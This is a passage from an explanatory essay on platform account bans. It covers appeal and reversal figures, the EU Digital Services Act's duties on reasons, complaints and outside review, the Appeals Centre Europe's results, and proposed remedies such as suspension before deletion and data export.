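Bans and appeals both grew almost eightfold, but reversals grew 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have reviewed appeals more carefully. The mix of bans could also have changed. The totals include accounts closed over terms of service and location, and a user can sometimes disprove a wrong guess about location with a simple document. Some appeals may concern bans from the previous period.

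Most banned users never appeal, so the overturn rate doesn't measure how often bans are wrong. If Anthropic's 42,000 reversals were correct, at least 0.4% of its bans were wrongful. A count of bans by reason, with appeals and reversals for each, would be much more useful because it would separate users whom Anthropic suspected of building a weapon from users who signed up in an unsupported country.

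### Reasons, complaints and outside review in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users three rights that apply to closed accounts. One of them, under Article 17, is the right to a clear and specific statement of reasons when a company that hosts users' content suspends or closes an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, whether the company used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision. A notice that reads "You broke our rules on child exploitation", without details of what the user did, hardly meets this standard.

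Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means. The law doesn't specify how much a person must do in each case. A reviewer who approves a hundred machine decisions at once could claim to supervise them but would catch few mistakes.

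Under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to a certified body outside the company. The platform must take part in good faith but does not have to follow the decision, and the user can still go to court. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The Hansons live in Portugal, so they could ask for outside review even though Meta told them no further review was possible.

Many companies do not appear to meet the first of these duties. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* reports that Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints under the act in 2025. The most common complaint was that platforms had restricted accounts or content without properly saying why. The regulator has opened 26 proceedings, several of them over the duty to give reasons and the handling of complaints.

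The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* is the largest published record of outside review. The Centre, a dispute body that covers six social media platforms, received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts between June 2025 and March 2026, and over 5,000 were within its scope. It could examine the content in fewer than 150 of those, less than 3%, because the platforms did not supply it for the rest. Some platforms said they could not find the content, and others sent only the short biography from the user's profile.

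Appeals Centre Europe overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine. Because there were so few cases, this result is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 27% to 43%. The platforms also determined which cases reached a decision, and they may have been more willing to supply content when they expected to win. The overturn rate in disputes over removed posts was 52%.

When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide in the user's favor by default. The platform can ignore such a decision, and the user often doesn't get the account back. The process can work when the platform takes part. In one case, TikTok supplied the post that had led to a Romanian user's suspension for hate speech. Appeals Centre Europe found that the post did not attack a protected group, and TikTok carried out the decision.

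Users accused of the most serious violations cannot use this route, because Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes about CSAM or hacked accounts. Neither Lucia nor Rodney could have appealed there. The CSAM exclusion is reasonable because a private body that collected suspected abuse material would face legal and practical difficulties. A specialized body with legal permission to view the material could take these cases, or staff could examine a file on the platform's premises.

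Reviewing the latest post also has limits when a ban rests on accumulated strikes. Appeals Centre Europe asks for the last piece of content that led to a suspension. If nine earlier strikes were wrong and the tenth was right, a review of the last post would support a ban that the full record does not justify.

EU law protects chatbot users less clearly than social media users. Anthropic publishes reports under the Digital Services Act only for certain Claude.ai features that fall within the Act's scope, so a user Anthropic bans over a private conversation may not have the same rights as someone Instagram bans over a post.

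### The case for secrecy and speed

Platforms have reasons to act quickly and explain little. A detailed explanation can teach abusers what to change. For example, a fraudster with a thousand accounts can vary one detail in each, compare the platform's responses and learn which messages get through. But a user only needs to know which item broke which rule, so the platform can keep its detector's score, its threshold and its list of hashes secret. Someone who deliberately uploaded an abuse video learns little from being told that the video was the reason for the termination.

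The number of accounts is a harder problem. According to Meta (2026), Facebook acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last three months of 2025, or about 12 million a day. At one minute each, reviewing them all would occupy 33,000 people every day. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues accept in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that platforms may need to ban such accounts in bulk, because one person with a script can create hundreds per second. But they would require human review before a platform permanently bans an established account run by a real person. EU law makes a related distinction by exempting deceptive, high-volume commercial content from the duty to give reasons.

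An account's age and history are useful for deciding who gets a human review. Giving established accounts priority is unfair to honest newcomers, and criminals can buy or steal old accounts, but a wrongly banned newcomer usually loses less than a long-time user. The large number of fake accounts is a poor reason to deny a review to someone with 17 years of posts.

Privacy law gives a company grounds to withhold some facts. Naming the conversation behind a ban may identify the person who reported it, who could be a child or a former partner. Article 17 requires the company to name the reporter only where strictly necessary. The company also must not send suspected abuse material back to the user, but it can give the date and place of the upload and describe the file in general terms. An outside body can still review cases that involve private content. YouTube, for example, has made a data-sharing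 agreement with Appeals Centre Europe.

Explaining an account closure can also warn a suspect before the police act, but the closure already gives much of this warning. If investigators need secrecy, they can ask the company to delay the explanation for a fixed time.

Speed matters most when someone is in danger, as the journalist was. But a company can suspend the account at once and decide later whether to close it for good, so the need for speed doesn't justify an immediate permanent ban. Quick appeals also carry risks. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, Constantin reports. A company has to confirm that the person asking for an account owns it, and some delay for this check protects users.

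### Workable remedies

A company should suspend an account before deleting it, and keep the data for at least as long as the user can appeal. EU users have six months to complain, and a dispute body may then need another 90 days. If the company deletes everything after a month, most of this time is useless. Keeping private data for longer also increases the risk to the user's privacy, so users should be able to ask for earlier deletion unless the police need the evidence.

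Anthropic already lets banned users log in to export their data or delete their accounts, though it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation. If Google had offered the same, the San Francisco father could have kept his mail and most of his photographs while he and Google disagreed about the medical pictures. An export does not replace an account that someone needs for work, but it preserves data that might be deleted before an appeal succeeds.

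The stated reason for a ban should include the item, the rule and the date, and the user should still be able to read it after losing access. Without these details, an innocent person has to guess what to explain. Lucia could have shown that her friend was 21 if Meta had told her that the bikini picture was the problem.

The appeal should go to someone who did not make the first decision and who reads the user's explanation before seeing the earlier verdict. This is practical even for a service that bans millions of accounts. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 61 people a day, compared with about 1,750 to review every ban with the same care. Automated programs could submit huge numbers of appeals, so a company may have to limit how many it accepts from accounts created in bulk.

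After a software fault, the company should restore every affected account without waiting for appeals, and reopen any appeals it has already rejected. It should also record why it reversed a ban, so that the same flag doesn't close the account again. Instagram banned Ryan a second time within days of its apology, and Meta suspended the Dutch shop owner's personal account again five minutes after restoring her accounts.
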